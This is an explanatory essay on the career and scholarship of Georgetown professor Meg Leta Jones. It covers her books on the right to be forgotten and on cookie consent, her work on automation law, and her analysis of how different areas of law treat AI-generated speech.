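# Meg Leta Jones: career and scholarship in law and technology

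## Legal training, doctorate and posts at Georgetown

Meg Leta Jones is a scholar of law and technology at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. She is a professor in the university's interdisciplinary master's program in Communication, Culture & Technology (CCT), which she has chaired since 1 July 2026. Her current faculty profile, Georgetown University's *Meg Jones*, describes her subject as "rules and technological change", with a focus on privacy, automation and families. She has written books on the right to be forgotten (a legal claim to have information about oneself deleted, hidden or anonymised after it has become public) and on the history of cookies and online consent.

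Much of that work deals with problems that AI regulators have inherited, though it does not start from artificial intelligence. Websites were asking people to agree to terms they had not read long before chatbots existed, and European lawmakers were worrying about decisions made by machines alone in the 1990s. Jones has studied both consent and automation. She also contributes to current enforcement by co-teaching a course at Georgetown's law school in which students do technical research for state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states. The course's subjects include AI guardrails, consumer manipulation and child safety (Georgetown University, 2026).

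### Illinois and Colorado

Jones came to internet law through music. She finished a bachelor's degree in sociology at the University of Illinois in three years, concentrating on music-related subcultures, then worked for a year at a financial planning company before returning to the university for law school. As a law student she co-founded a campus record label and took part in community radio, according to her ATLAS Institute alumni page, *Meg Leta (Ambrose) Jones*. Her legal studies focused on digital copyright in music, according to a 2012 biography on the event site Sched, and she received her law degree in 2008. American record companies had spent the previous five years suing people who shared songs online, so students of music copyright in that period could closely observe a conflict between new technology and existing law.

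She then moved to the University of Colorado Boulder for a doctorate in Technology, Media & Society at the ATLAS Institute, an interdisciplinary institute on the engineering side of the university. Her adviser was Paul Ohm, then a professor at Colorado's law school, who later moved to Georgetown and now teaches the attorneys general course with her. Her Ph.D. is in engineering and applied science, but her dissertation was about a legal right.

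In 2012 her research interests included censorship and privacy law in different countries, information retrieval, reputation, and what she called information lifecycles, the stages a piece of information passes through after someone creates it. She brought these together in her dissertation, *Digital Oblivion: A Right to be Forgotten for the Internet Age*, which she completed in 2013. Her first book, *Ctrl+Z*, covers the same subject and seeks a middle way between the options Georgetown University summarises as "easy forgetting or none at all".

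Jones published as Meg Leta Ambrose until about the time she joined Georgetown. Her article *You Are What Google Says You Are* (Ambrose, 2012), published in the *International Review of Information Ethics* in July 2012, has separate sub-sections on code, norms and law. By considering code and norms alongside law, she accepted that a statute may not be the best solution. Her division resembles one that the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had made familiar a decade earlier, when he argued that software design, social custom and markets regulate behaviour online just as statutes do.

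Jones also held several research posts in these years. The Federalist Society's *Meg Leta Jones*, a biography on the site of a conservative and libertarian lawyers' organisation that keeps such pages for people who have taken part in its events, gives the fullest list:

- a project in Colorado's computer science department with money from the National Science Foundation;
- the Silicon Flatirons Center, a technology policy center at Colorado's law school;
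- Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society, now the Berkman Klein Center;
- CableLabs, the research laboratory of the cable industry.

The list does not include dates or her role at each place, but according to the 2012 biography, she was a graduate fellow in computer science and a research assistant at Silicon Flatirons at the same time. She therefore worked alongside both engineers and lawyers while she wrote her dissertation.

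### A legal scholar outside a law school

Jones joined the Georgetown faculty in 2013, the year she finished her doctorate. Although she had a law degree and had written her dissertation on a legal right, she took a post in the Communication, Culture & Technology program (CCT) rather than in a law school.

Georgetown conceived CCT in the early 1990s, as digital networks were starting to spread, and opened it in 1996. Martin Irvine, its founding director, argues in Georgetown University's *Study Digital Culture As It Evolves* that a world of interdependent social and technical systems "demands more than one discipline". Students therefore assemble their own degrees from courses in CCT and elsewhere in the university. Graduates work in fields including journalism, data analysis, politics, business and consultancy. CCT offers an M.A. and an accelerated version of it for Georgetown undergraduates,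 according to Georgetown University's *About the Program*.

An American law school has the narrower primary task of training lawyers. Its students usually spend three years on a J.D., starting with a common set of subjects such as contracts and torts, and then take a bar exam. Most of their professors have law degrees and build their reputations largely through articles in law reviews, which other law professors, judges and practising lawyers read. A CCT degree does not qualify anyone to practise law, and professors in the programme cannot assume that their students have read a court opinion.

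Her colleagues also come from different fields. Georgetown University's *Faculty* lists eleven core faculty members, including Irvine as an emeritus professor. J.R. Osborn has written a book that connects tenth-century Arabic calligraphy with Unicode, the standard that computers use to represent the world's scripts. Laura DeNardis is an expert on internet governance, the technical and political arrangements that keep the network running. Jeanine Turner also holds a chair in business communication at Georgetown's business school. The part-time teachers include a senior researcher at the Pew Research Center and a senior economist at the Federal Communications Commission, the federal agency that regulates broadcasting and telecommunications.

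Jones's two kinds of training meet in science and technology studies, a field in which historians, sociologists and others examine how people come to build and use machines the way they do. A lawyer will usually ask which statute covers a cookie, the small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and whether the site needs permission. A scholar of technology studies also asks why engineers designed the cookie that way, whom the design suited and what part the law played at the time, and so treats the cookie as something that could have turned out differently.

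Jones still does legal scholarship. When Georgetown's provost, the university's chief academic officer, honoured her in 2023, the citation listed her books with NYU Press and MIT Press and her articles in technology, public policy and law journals. It described her methods as comparative, interpretive, legal and historical. A book by Jones is therefore likely to spend as long on where a rule and a device came from as on what the rule requires, and it won't suit someone who needs advice on complying with a privacy statute.

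### From assistant professor to chair

Jones began at Georgetown as an assistant professor. By 2022 she was an associate professor and a fellow of the university's gender and justice initiative, according to Georgetown University's *Current Fellows*. Her fellowship project was "feminist cyberlaw", a proposed field that examines how gender, race, sexuality and disability shape the internet and its laws. She edited a volume on the subject with Amanda Levendowski.

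In 2023, Georgetown named Jones a Provost's Distinguished Associate Professor. Departments nominate candidates, a committee of senior faculty reviews them, and recipients hold the title for up to five years or until they become full professors. Jones was one of five that year, with colleagues from public policy, sociology, economics and computer science. Georgetown University's *Announcing the 2023 Provost's Distinguished Associate Professors* (2023) called her a rare "superconnector" whose work joins law, policy, ethics, information studies and public opinion. An employer's praise is weak evidence of a scholar's standing in the field, but the announcement is more informative about her work within the university. It credits her with a large part in setting up the Tech & Society Initiative, a master's program in law and technology, and the Center for Digital Ethics, including the design of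 an undergraduate program in technology, ethics and society.

Jones was promoted to full professor between that announcement and the summer of 2026. The promotion probably came before she became chair, because *Meg Leta Jones*, an undated biography from the National Law Review, describes her as a professor but not as chair. She succeeded Turner, who had been director of CCT since 1 July 2023.

She became chair of CCT while the program was moving from Georgetown's Graduate School of Arts & Sciences to the College of Arts & Sciences, where she has her main appointment. The university began to break up the Graduate School on 1 July 2025. According to Georgetown University's *About Us*, the purpose was to give individual schools more say over the academic decisions of their own graduate programs. As chair, Jones has said that the program's purpose in a time of technological change is "to not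 merely keep pace with these shifts but to shape them".

Her stated interests have also changed across her successive biographies. As an assistant professor, she listed her focus as privacy, data protection and automation, with robotics law and engineering ethics among her wider interests. As an associate professor, she replaced data protection with memory and innovation in the short description. Privacy and automation have remained throughout. More recently she has added families, and she now spends much of her time on family technology policy.

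### Current and former affiliations

Jones has three affiliations at Georgetown besides CCT. She is a founding faculty member of the Center for Digital Ethics, which DeNardis directs and which has space on both the main and law campuses. She has a secondary appointment as professor at the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which is best known for bioethics. She is also a faculty affiliate of Georgetown Law's Institute for Technology Law & Policy (the Tech Institute), which researches and teaches how law should deal with new technologies. Her course with Ohm runs there, so her work reaches law students even though her main post is elsewhere in the university.

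Older biographies, many still online, list more posts. Georgetown University's *Meg Leta Jones*, which dates from her time as an associate professor, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Meg Leta Jones* both list her as a fellow of the Georgetown Ethics Lab and visiting faculty at the Brussels Privacy Hub, a center for privacy and data protection research at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. They also list her as core faculty in the Science, Technology and International Affairs program at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, a position she still held in 2023. An even older page from the Federalist Society lists an affiliation with the law school's Center for Privacy & Technology. Her current profile includes none of these four posts, so it is safest to treat them as past.

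## Her books on the right to be forgotten, cookies and internet law

Jones's first book, *Ctrl+Z: The Right to Be Forgotten* (New York University Press, 2016), takes its title from the keyboard shortcut for "undo". It concerns true information online that anyone can find years later by typing a person's name into a search engine. *Internet Privacy Doesn’t Mean A Thing … Yet* (Jones, 2016), an extract from the introduction, opens with two cases that courts on opposite sides of the Atlantic decided on 13 May 2014.

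The European case began when Mario Costeja González asked a Spanish newspaper to take down information about a sale of his property connected with insolvency proceedings. The newspaper refused, and Google refused to remove the search results. The Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to edit the results for his name because the information was "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive" in relation to the search engine's purposes. In the American case, two contestants lost their places on *American Idol* after websites reported their earlier arrests. They sued Viacom, MTV and others, and a court in Tennessee dismissed every claim. Some were filed too late, because Tennessee allows one year for a defamation suit, however long the page stays up. The rest failed because American law seldom awards damages for publishing something true.

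The European ruling was narrower than the name "right to be forgotten" suggests. Google had to remove the link from the results of searches for the man's name, but the newspaper could keep its page, and other searches could still lead to it.

Jones finds both a ban on deletion and deletion on demand too crude. She asks readers to imagine that the worst thing they have ever done is online, where an employer or a grandchild may find it. She also asks them to imagine the biggest jerk they have ever met, who will abuse whatever rule they write. Deletion on demand would be easy for the jerk to abuse, while a ban on deletion fails people like Jacqueline Laurent-Auger. A private boys' school where she had taught drama for fifteen years declined to renew her contract because of a handful of erotic films she had made nearly fifty years earlier, when nobody could have expected pupils to find them on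 a computer.

### How information ages

Jones had for years disputed the assumption, held by many people on both sides of this debate, that whatever goes online stays there. *It's About Time* (2013), which she published as Ambrose in the *Stanford Technology Law Review*, cites a finding by Daniel Gomes and Mário Silva that 59 percent of web content disappears within a week and 85 percent within a year. Their research covered web pages in 2006 and 2007. In the book, Jones adds a Harvard Law School team's finding that about half the web addresses in US Supreme Court opinions no longer lead to the original material.

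Averages like these are little comfort to an individual. Newspapers with digital archives and sites that make money from mug shots have a reason to keep their pages online, and those pages are the most likely to hurt someone. But her argument doesn't depend on everything vanishing. Writing as Ambrose in 2012, she warned that valuable information may easily disappear while harmful information of little value remains, because nobody has taken responsibility for choosing between them.

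Her alternative is the information life cycle, which divides the life of a piece of information into phases according to the needs it serves. A review in Inside Higher Ed offers a test case in which a local newspaper reports in 1990 that a young man has been jailed for vandalism. He works steadily and stays out of trouble for the next 25 years. Then the newspaper digitises its archive and Google indexes it.

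When the report appears, it is accurate and current, and it runs alongside other news from the same week. People in the town have good reason to read it. Hardly anyone would say the young man should be able to suppress it.

The report remains true about 1990 but becomes a worse guide to the man as the years pass. Ambrose writes that old information may misrepresent the present, lose its context or stop being relevant. A landlord deciding whether to rent him a flat in 2000 would learn less from the report than one deciding in 1991.

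Eventually the information becomes what Jones calls expired. If an employer finds the article in 2015 and turns him down, he misses out on a job, and the employer may miss out on a good worker by relying on outdated information. Jones counts harm to the searcher as well as to the person being searched for, and concludes that a life-cycle approach rarely justifies leaving expired information easy to find.

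Some uses remain, and a few grow with age. A historian of the town may want the complete 1990 newspaper, including names. If the man runs for mayor, voters could reasonably take a new interest in his record. *It's About Time* deals with such revived interest, so the cycle can't mean deleting every story at a set age.

This way of thinking is useful in practice because information can be made harder to find without being destroyed. The legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger had warned that digital records would tether people to their pasts forever. Jones describes the tether as a "structure of discoverability", made up of servers, address look-ups, search-engine crawlers and ranking systems, and people can alter any of those parts. In an October 2018 debate, transcribed in the Federalist Society's *The Right To Be Forgotten*, a Minnesota judge asked what to do about witnesses who searched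 for their names and found, at the top of the results, his published opinions describing them as not credible. Jones suggested adding a small file that tells search engines not to crawl the page, or removing the names from the online copy. The full record would stay available through official channels.

She had earlier collected other examples of information stewardship, the idea that people who hold or post information should look after it as a librarian looks after a collection. The message board 4chan deletes threads that nobody replies to. Wikipedia's editors left a teenager's name out of the article about the video that made him famous. Ambrose proposed that websites remind users, after a set time, of what they had posted about somebody else and ask whether they want to anonymise, hide, delete or keep it. She was much less keen on reputation firms, which then charged from $15 a month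 to bury unwelcome search results under flattering ones. These firms suppress valuable information as readily as worthless information. Their success also undermines the American complaint that a right to be forgotten would "edit" the internet, because people were already paying these firms to do that.

The weak point of the life cycle approach is knowing when information has expired. Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Arizona who opposed Jones in the 2018 debate, argued that neither Google nor anyone else can know whether an old fact matters to a particular searcher. Her example was the 1982 calendar that had just become important in the Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. She also thought that people would learn to judge one another more sensibly if they saw more of everyone's past, and that removing information would interrupt this learning.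 Jones was sceptical that people would learn this. She saw a generation growing up afraid of mistakes because adults had told them that the internet never forgets. The life cycle approach only partly answers Bambauer's objection about relevance. It keeps the record for historians, but does little for a future business partner who would want to know about an old debt but doesn't think to look beyond Google.

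### Two legal cultures

In the United States, the reformed vandal can ask the newspaper to take down its article, but the newspaper can refuse. In several European countries, he could invoke laws against referring to a person's criminal record once it is no longer news or the person has reformed, and he could ask Google to remove the link.

Jones traces the difference to older law. American privacy rights mostly restrain the government, and courts give great weight to free expression. Germany has a right of personality that gives people some control over how others portray them in public. The French *droit à l'oubli*, or right to oblivion, grew out of early cases about photographs. Several European countries used such rights to help people return to ordinary life after a criminal sentence. Separately, the data protection laws of the 1970s and 1980s often let people require the powerful organisations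 that then ran mainframe computers to erase records.

The United States has its own versions of the idea. The Fair Credit Reporting Act limits how long old debts can count against a borrower, and the treatment of bankruptcy and juvenile records rests on a similar principle. But courts have been less protective of people's pasts when the press is involved. William James Sidis, a former child prodigy who had retreated into obscurity, lost his lawsuit over a magazine profile that revealed what had become of him.

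Milan (2016), reviewing *Ctrl+Z* for *Times Higher Education*, objected that Jones describes the European system through the lens of American law. The objection has some merit. A reviewer for *Surveillance & Society*, in *Review of Jones, Meg Leta. 2018. Ctrl+Z* (2020), also found that the recommendations mostly suit countries that have yet to develop a consistent right to be forgotten. They are less useful to lawyers in countries that already have one, such as Germany. But Jones does not want either system to become more like the other. She regards privacy as a universal urge that each culture has to regulate in its own way, and she argues against a single international framework. When Reddit users asked about France's fine on Google for leaving a link up on its global site, Jones answered that countries should generally set their own privacy laws and respect those of other countries.

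Milan's other objection was to the way Jones connects "digital redemption" with the human practice of forgiving. Milan called this a moralising argument that would persuade few people in Europe. Yet the European right itself grew partly out of the rehabilitation of offenders, so the theme is hardly foreign there. A better objection is that forgiveness fits only some cases. It suits a vandal, but not a person who was wrongly arrested or a woman whose former partner has posted intimate photographs of her, since neither has done anything that needs forgiving. Horten (2016), in *Book Review*, written for the London School of Economics, found the discussion of forgiveness interesting but was not sure that it helped towards a policy solution.

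### Who should decide

Jones supports a right to be forgotten but dislikes the way Europe set it up. After the 2014 ruling, people sent their requests directly to Google, whose staff weighed each person's privacy against the public interest and published very little about their reasons. In *The right to be forgotten*, Jones, Zeide and colleagues reported that by April 2015 Google had received requests covering 867,930 links and removed 305,095 of them. In 2018 Jones said she had checked the company's figures almost every week for about four years and the removal rate was "weirdly always 44 percent", though she did not know why and did not expect to find out.

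Her most specific proposal predates the book. *Speaking of forgetting* (Ambrose, 2014) builds on the distinction between a right to delete and a right to oblivion that she and the Belgian scholar Jef Ausloos had drawn the year before. The right to delete would cover data trails, the records that companies collect as people use websites and apps. People could demand that the company delete these records. The right to oblivion would cover information that someone has made public, such as a news article, and a person would need a court order to have it removed, much as in a defamation case. Each country's judges could decide how to balance privacy and speech, and companies would not have to take material down just because someone sent them a notice.

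This would deal with much of the secrecy and discourage the jerk. It would also cost more, because Google's form is free, while going to court takes money and usually a lawyer. Jones has pointed out that victims of revenge porn and wrongful arrest often have few resources. By 2018 she was speaking of local authorities instead of courts, which might be cheaper and would still leave the decision with people who answer to the public.

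Reviewers who wanted a single recommendation from *Ctrl+Z* were disappointed. PopMatters' review, *Ctrl+Z by Meg Leta Jones*, gave the book six out of ten and complained that it circles the problem instead of looking for solutions. The *Surveillance & Society* reviewer found it hard to tell Jones's recommendations from her explanations of what a theory would imply. Horten praised the scenarios in which Jones works through different kinds of request, but wanted more on how to stop politicians from erasing their pasts, which many Europeans consider the most important question.

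European law has since moved some way towards her concerns. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, includes a right to erasure in Article 17. Korenhof, Ausloos and colleagues, including Jones, had argued in 2015 that time should play a pivotal role in decisions under that article. The European Court of Human Rights' case-law factsheet, *Right to be forgotten*, now lists the time elapsed among the factors that affect the choice of measure. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice also held that European law does not oblige Google to remove links from its search engine worldwide, and Google still makes the initial decision on removal requests.

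### Who is consenting

Jones has described the right to be forgotten as a response to how hard it is for people to manage their data at the start, when a website asks for permission and they click "accept". The right gives them some control afterwards. Her second book, *The Character of Consent: The History of Cookies and the Future of Technology Policy* (MIT Press, June 2024), is about the moment when they are asked for permission.

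In *The Character of Consent*, Jones (2024) examines who is consenting when someone clicks to agree online. She argues that the same click comes from three legal figures: the data subject of data protection law, the user of communications privacy law and the privacy consumer of consumer protection law. Most proposals for fixing online consent instead address how people give it, calling for shorter notices, plainer words or a "reject" button as large as the "accept" button.

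When someone opens a news site, the site may store one cookie to keep them logged in, and an advertising company may store another to recognise them on other sites.

Under the GDPR, a website visitor is a data subject, a person whom the data could identify. The site must have a legal ground for processing the visitor's data, such as consent. If it relies on consent, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. After the visit, the visitor can still ask to see the data or have it erased.

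Communications privacy law treats a person online as a user with a device and a connection that others should not interfere with. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires a site to get the user's consent before storing an advertising cookie on their computer or reading it back, even if the cookie contains nothing personal. A login cookie needs no consent, because the service the user asked for won't work without it. American wiretapping law also allows interception with consent, but that consent doesn't always have to come from the person browsing. In 2001 a federal court in New York rejected a claim against the advertising company DoubleClick partly because it regarded the websites as the "users", and they had agreed to the tracking.

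A web user treated as a privacy consumer is party to a bargain, which the law requires to be honest. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In general, a site can track her without asking, provided that it doesn't mislead her about it. Google agreed to pay $22.5 million in 2012 after the commission accused it of telling users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not place tracking cookies and then placing them.

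The banner on the news site therefore has to meet several legal requirements. A design that satisfies an American consumer regulator may fail the GDPR, and even a perfect GDPR notice comes too late if the site has already put the cookie on the visitor's computer. Making the banner clearer will not remove the differences between these requirements.

### The history of the cookie

Jones looks for the origin of each figure in the legal history of computing. In *The Character of Consent*, the chapter "Computing the Data Subject" comes before "Networking the User". This order makes sense because lawmakers created the data subject when governments and large companies kept records on mainframes that ordinary people never touched, while the user had a terminal and sent messages over a network.

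Lou Montulli, an engineer at the browser company Netscape, invented the cookie in 1994 as a small file that let websites remember visitors. The early web kept no record of a visitor from one page to the next, so a shop could not tell that the person paying was the person who had filled the basket a minute earlier. Engineers call keeping such a record "maintaining state". Advertisers soon saw that a company with content on many sites could use cookies to follow a person between them. In 1997 an internet standards body advised browser makers to block these third-party cookies by default, but the leading browsers went on accepting them.

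European lawmakers treated cookies as a matter of communications privacy. In 2002 they required websites to tell people about cookies and let them refuse, and in 2009 they required consent instead. The GDPR then raised the standard for consent, and cookie banners spread across the web. European law had combined the user's right to an undisturbed device with the much stricter consent required for a data subject. Meanwhile, American companies answered mainly to consumer law and focused on privacy policies.

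Jones concludes that cookies have made the internet "invasive, limited, and clunky". Her publisher advertises "bold new approaches" to making technology policy. Her analysis most directly suggests that lawmakers should decide which of the three figures they want to protect, and from what, before they write another rule that depends on people clicking to consent.

### The cookie that did not retire

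The publisher's description of *The Character of Consent* also described the cookie as "set for retirement in 2024". This referred to Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, the most widely used browser. The plan did not cover cookies that a site sets for its own purposes, such as keeping someone logged in. Apple's Safari already blocked third-party cookies, and Google began blocking them for one percent of Chrome users in January 2024.

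Google abandoned the plan in July 2024, about a month after the book came out, and said it would ask Chrome users to choose. In April 2025 it dropped the planned prompt and left the choice in the browser's existing settings. That October it retired most of the advertising tools it had built to replace the cookies.

The cookie's failed retirement makes the book's marketing look more dated than its argument. Jones's question would also apply to whatever replaced the cookie, since a company that recognises people in some other way still has to know whose permission it needs. If anything, the failure shows how much of privacy policy depends on one browser maker's commercial decisions.

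The European Commission has also tried to reduce the number of cookie banners. In 2025 it gave up on a long-delayed replacement for the ePrivacy Directive, and that November it proposed that sites let people refuse cookies with a single click and wait six months before asking again. Browsers would eventually send people's choices to websites automatically. The proposal, which needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, would also move the rules on cookies that involve personal data from the ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR. In Jones's terms, the Commission wanted the law to treat people as data subjects in many cases where it had treated them as users. Consumer law and the rules for non-personal information would remain separate.

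### Feminist Cyberlaw

Jones's other book of June 2024 was *Feminist Cyberlaw*, the collection that grew out of the same interest as her fellowship project. She edited it with Levendowski, a law professor at Georgetown, and the University of California Press published it. When Jones announced it to a mailing list for historians of computing, she added class to the project's earlier list of concerns. *Feminist Cyberlaw* argues that internet law has never applied to an average person without a body or a social position, even when lawmakers wrote as if it did. *Ctrl+Z* had already given some reasons to think so. It describes revenge porn sites that exist to humiliate women, and a rule that treats the women's photographs as just another piece of true information will not affect everyone equally.

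## Her work on automation and AI-generated speech

While she was finishing *Ctrl+Z*, Jones was writing about decisions that computers make about people. If a bank's software rejects a loan application without any employee looking at it, an applicant in Europe can usually ask for a person to review the decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. An applicant in the United States can demand the reasons for the refusal but generally has no right to a human reviewer.

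In *The right to a human in the loop*, Jones (2017) traces this difference to the hopes and fears each side had about computers decades ago. A human in the loop is someone who takes part in an automated decision or can review it. European lawmakers gave people a right to one because they thought that letting a machine alone judge someone was an affront to human dignity. France restricted such decisions in 1978, and the European Union followed in 1995. American policymakers were more inclined to encourage full automation because they expected computers to be fairer and more objective than people. Neither side was obviously right. A human reviewer may bring back the prejudice that the bank bought the software to avoid, but software trained on old loan decisions may have picked up the same prejudice.

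### Adding or removing a person

Jones had already questioned whether putting a person in the loop achieves much by itself. In *The Ironies of Automation Law*, Jones (2015) examines five cases in which American or European authorities tried to solve a problem by adding a person to an automated process or removing one. The cases cover railroad safety, warrantless police searches, traffic enforcement, robocalls and the European right to a human decision. She argues that each attempt left the value the authorities wanted to protect less secure than before.

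In the oldest case, Congress ordered railroads in 1893 to fit automatic couplers, which replaced the dangerous work of joining freight cars by hand. In 1894, one railroad employee in 428 died at work and one in 33 was injured. After the railroads had complied, one in 357 died and one in 19 was injured. Jones attributes the increase to Congress automating a task without considering how the workers dealt with the cars and with one another. The rates began to improve after 1910, when Congress required better accident reports and inspections and railroads started safety programs.

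These figures are weak evidence that automation backfired. They cover all accidents to railroad workers, so the couplers could have saved lives while heavier traffic or fuller reporting raised the total. They do support the more modest claim that a new device was not enough to make the railroads safe.

Jones took her title from Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Engineers tend to automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator to do the hard parts and monitor a machine that rarely fails. People are bad at such monitoring. They come to trust the machine and lose their skills, so they are poorly prepared to take over when it fails. For example, a bank employee who approves hundreds of automated refusals a day is technically in the loop, but may not catch many mistakes.

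Later scholars developed the same criticism. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn policymakers against inserting a person simply to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, because people and machines working together create problems of their own. Jones's alternative was a preliminary set of seven Fair Automation Practices Principles. They ask designers to:

- assess the risks;
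- make the process transparent;
- detect and correct errors;
- take care in sensitive situations;
- test for discrimination;
- compare different ways of dividing the work between people and machines;
- list what they can and cannot predict.

For the bank, this would mean working out what a reviewer could realistically notice before giving anyone the job.

### Does technology drive law?

In January 2016, Jones attended a workshop in Washington on policy for autonomous systems. Industry representatives pointed out that ordinary cars could already park themselves, while others predicted major changes to jobs, traffic and insurance. Both sides seemed to assume that driverless cars needed new laws only if the technology was really new.

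Jones (2017) rejects that assumption in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, a draft of an article she published in 2018. She criticises technological exceptionalism. Ryan Calo, a law professor, calls a technology exceptional when bringing it into the mainstream requires systematic legal change to preserve or replace an existing balance of values. He thought robots would qualify because they act physically on the world, adapt their behaviour and lead people to treat them as social beings. Jack Balkin, another law professor, had already objected that people keep finding new uses for a technology, so it may be unhelpful to single out certain features at one moment and call them essential. Kaminski (2023) quotes this objection alongside Jones's article.

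Jones tests the theory by comparing the printing press, cameras, computers, the internet and drones across different societies. If a technology's features drove the law, she reasons, the same sequence should appear everywhere: the technology arrives, existing law falls short and lawmakers change it. She finds far too much variation to support the theory. She considers exceptionalism a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that law and society can only react. She thinks lawyers who accept it will always be trying to catch up with new inventions.

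Her comparison is a good answer to the view that a technology dictates a particular law, but a weaker answer to the view that a technology can force lawmakers to make a choice. Cheap cameras raised the question of photographing strangers in both France and the United States, though the two countries answered it differently. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), which cites Jones, finds that the training, outputs and supply chain of generative AI all depart from the assumptions behind existing rules. But it also recommends regulating uses and effects rather than technical specifications, which is close to what Jones wants.

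### The wrong question about AI

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, had reached a similar view in a different way. In *Authorship, Disrupted*, Kaminski (2017) argues that a feature of a technology disrupts the law only because the law makes that feature relevant. For example, a machine that writes poems poses a problem for copyright law, which is concerned with human authorship, but not for fire codes.

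Kaminski and Jones applied this idea to chatbots in *Constructing AI Speech*, an April 2024 essay for the *Yale Law Journal Forum*. They argue that it is a mistake to ask whether AI-generated content "disrupts" the law, because the question implies that law only reacts to technology and obscures the fact that something disruptive in one area of law may be routine in another.

They call their method the legal construction of technology. It starts with an area of law rather than with the machine. The first step is to identify the objects that this law deals with, such as speakers or consumers, and the next is to ask what values it serves and which institutions apply it. Together, these show what an AI system is under that law and which of its features cause problems. Repeating this for other areas of law gives policymakers a range of tools to choose from according to the values they want to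 protect.

Jones takes a similar approach in her second book, where she identifies three legal figures behind one click on a cookie banner. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (Figueroa, 2026) discusses another example, search engines, at length. In 2003, a federal court in Oklahoma treated Google's rankings as opinions protected as free speech. In the Costeja case, Europe's highest court instead treated search results as the processing of personal data.

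### One bad answer under four kinds of law

Kaminski and Jones apply the method to four areas of law. The objects and values in the table come from their essay. The third column, added here, lists the bodies that usually apply each kind of law.

| Area of law | What the AI system is | Who usually decides | Main values | Is lack of intent a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Amendment | A source of possible speech | Courts | The goals of free speech, such as open debate | Yes |
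| Content moderation | Part of a communications platform or network | Platforms and courts, plus regulators in Europe | Preventing harm while protecting speech and innovation | No |
| Risk regulation | A risky, complex system | Regulators, often relying on companies' own assessments | Reducing physical harm and harm to dignity | No |
| Consumer protection | Something a business offers to consumers | Consumer agencies, state attorneys general and courts | Fair and efficient markets | No |

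Suppose a woman photographs some wild mushrooms and asks a chatbot whether she can eat them. The chatbot says they are safe, but they are poisonous, and she ends up in hospital.

If she sues for negligence, the company may argue that the First Amendment protects the answer. A court would then face what Figueroa reports as Kaminski and Jones's threshold question, which is whether there is speech rather than whether there is a speaker. She could still win if the court found that there was speech, because the First Amendment does not protect every statement it covers. Defamation, for example, is speech that the law can punish. Kaminski drew this distinction between coverage and protection in February 2024, when she reviewed other scholars' work for Jotwell. She had little doubt that the First Amendment covers AI output and said that her co-authors agreed. However, she did not name them, and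 she had also written on the subject with Toni Massaro and Helen Norton, so the remark is not good evidence of Jones's opinion. In *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0*, Massaro, Norton and Kaminski had argued that the First Amendment may protect even speech by hypothetical machines that can actually think.

The woman's chances might depend on what the court compared the chatbot to. Jane Bambauer, who had debated Jones about the right to be forgotten, wrote one of the articles in Kaminski's review. She argues that if a chatbot is like a book, its developer should not be liable. A federal appeals court had protected the publisher of a mushroom guide on similar facts. If the chatbot is more like a doctor or lawyer giving advice, the developer may owe the user greater care. Nina Brown, writing about defamation, prefers to treat a chatbot as a product, which could be defective if the developer used data full of falsehoods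 or failed to test it.

The machine's lack of intent can cause difficulty here. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government must prove something about a speaker's state of mind before punishing a threat. A chatbot has no state of mind, and its developer has probably never seen the answer. Kaminski was unsure that courts would accept a product liability approach given the Supreme Court's emphasis on intent, though she thought the reasoning in *Counterman* left some room for it.

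Content moderation law deals with the services that carry information. In the United States, Section 230 shields online services from liability for what other people post. If the woman posts the chatbot's answer in an online foraging group and another member relies on it, the law will generally protect the site that hosts the group. It fits the chatbot's developer less naturally, because the developer's own system composed the answer. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires very large search engines and platforms to assess risks, allow audits and give approved researchers access to data, regardless of whether a machine meant to mislead anyone.

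Risk regulation applies before the woman picks a mushroom. A regulator can ask whether the company tested its model for dangerous advice, how often the model failed and what the company did about it. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose models. Risk regulation can also address harm to dignity, as in the case Figueroa describes, where a chatbot falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment on a trip to Alaska that never took place. Its main weakness for the woman is that preventive rules don't usually pay hospital bills.

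Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat the company's advertising as deceptive, without proving intent, if it promoted the chatbot as a safe way to identify food. The chatbot's design also matters, because FTC guidance warns that manipulation can be unfair or deceptive when it leads people to act against their own goals. The guidance mentions advertisements within a chatbot's answers. The woman's case would be much stronger if a seller of foraging kits had paid for a favourable answer. The company would be harder to pursue if it had made modest claims and displayed a clear warning.

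### Is chatbot output protected speech?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston and an adviser to the Center for AI Safety, makes an argument that would remove much of the First Amendment problem. Salib (2024) argues that speech is protected only if a protected speaker is communicating something. In his view, AI systems have no constitutional rights, the user has only asked a question, and the developer has built a system that can produce almost any opinion, including many that nobody at the company has considered. He compares the developer to a parent, whose child's words are not the parent's own expression. He would still give AI outputs some lesser protection, because the First Amendment also limits how far governments can restrict tools that help people speak.

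On this view, the woman's lawsuit would face few constitutional obstacles. But Salib's argument gives little weight to her interest in receiving information. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. A patient asking a chatbot about a diagnosis has a similar interest in hearing the answer. A Lawfare article also warns that if machine output had no First Amendment protection, a state could censor it by banning platforms from carrying it or requiring proof that a real person was behind each post.

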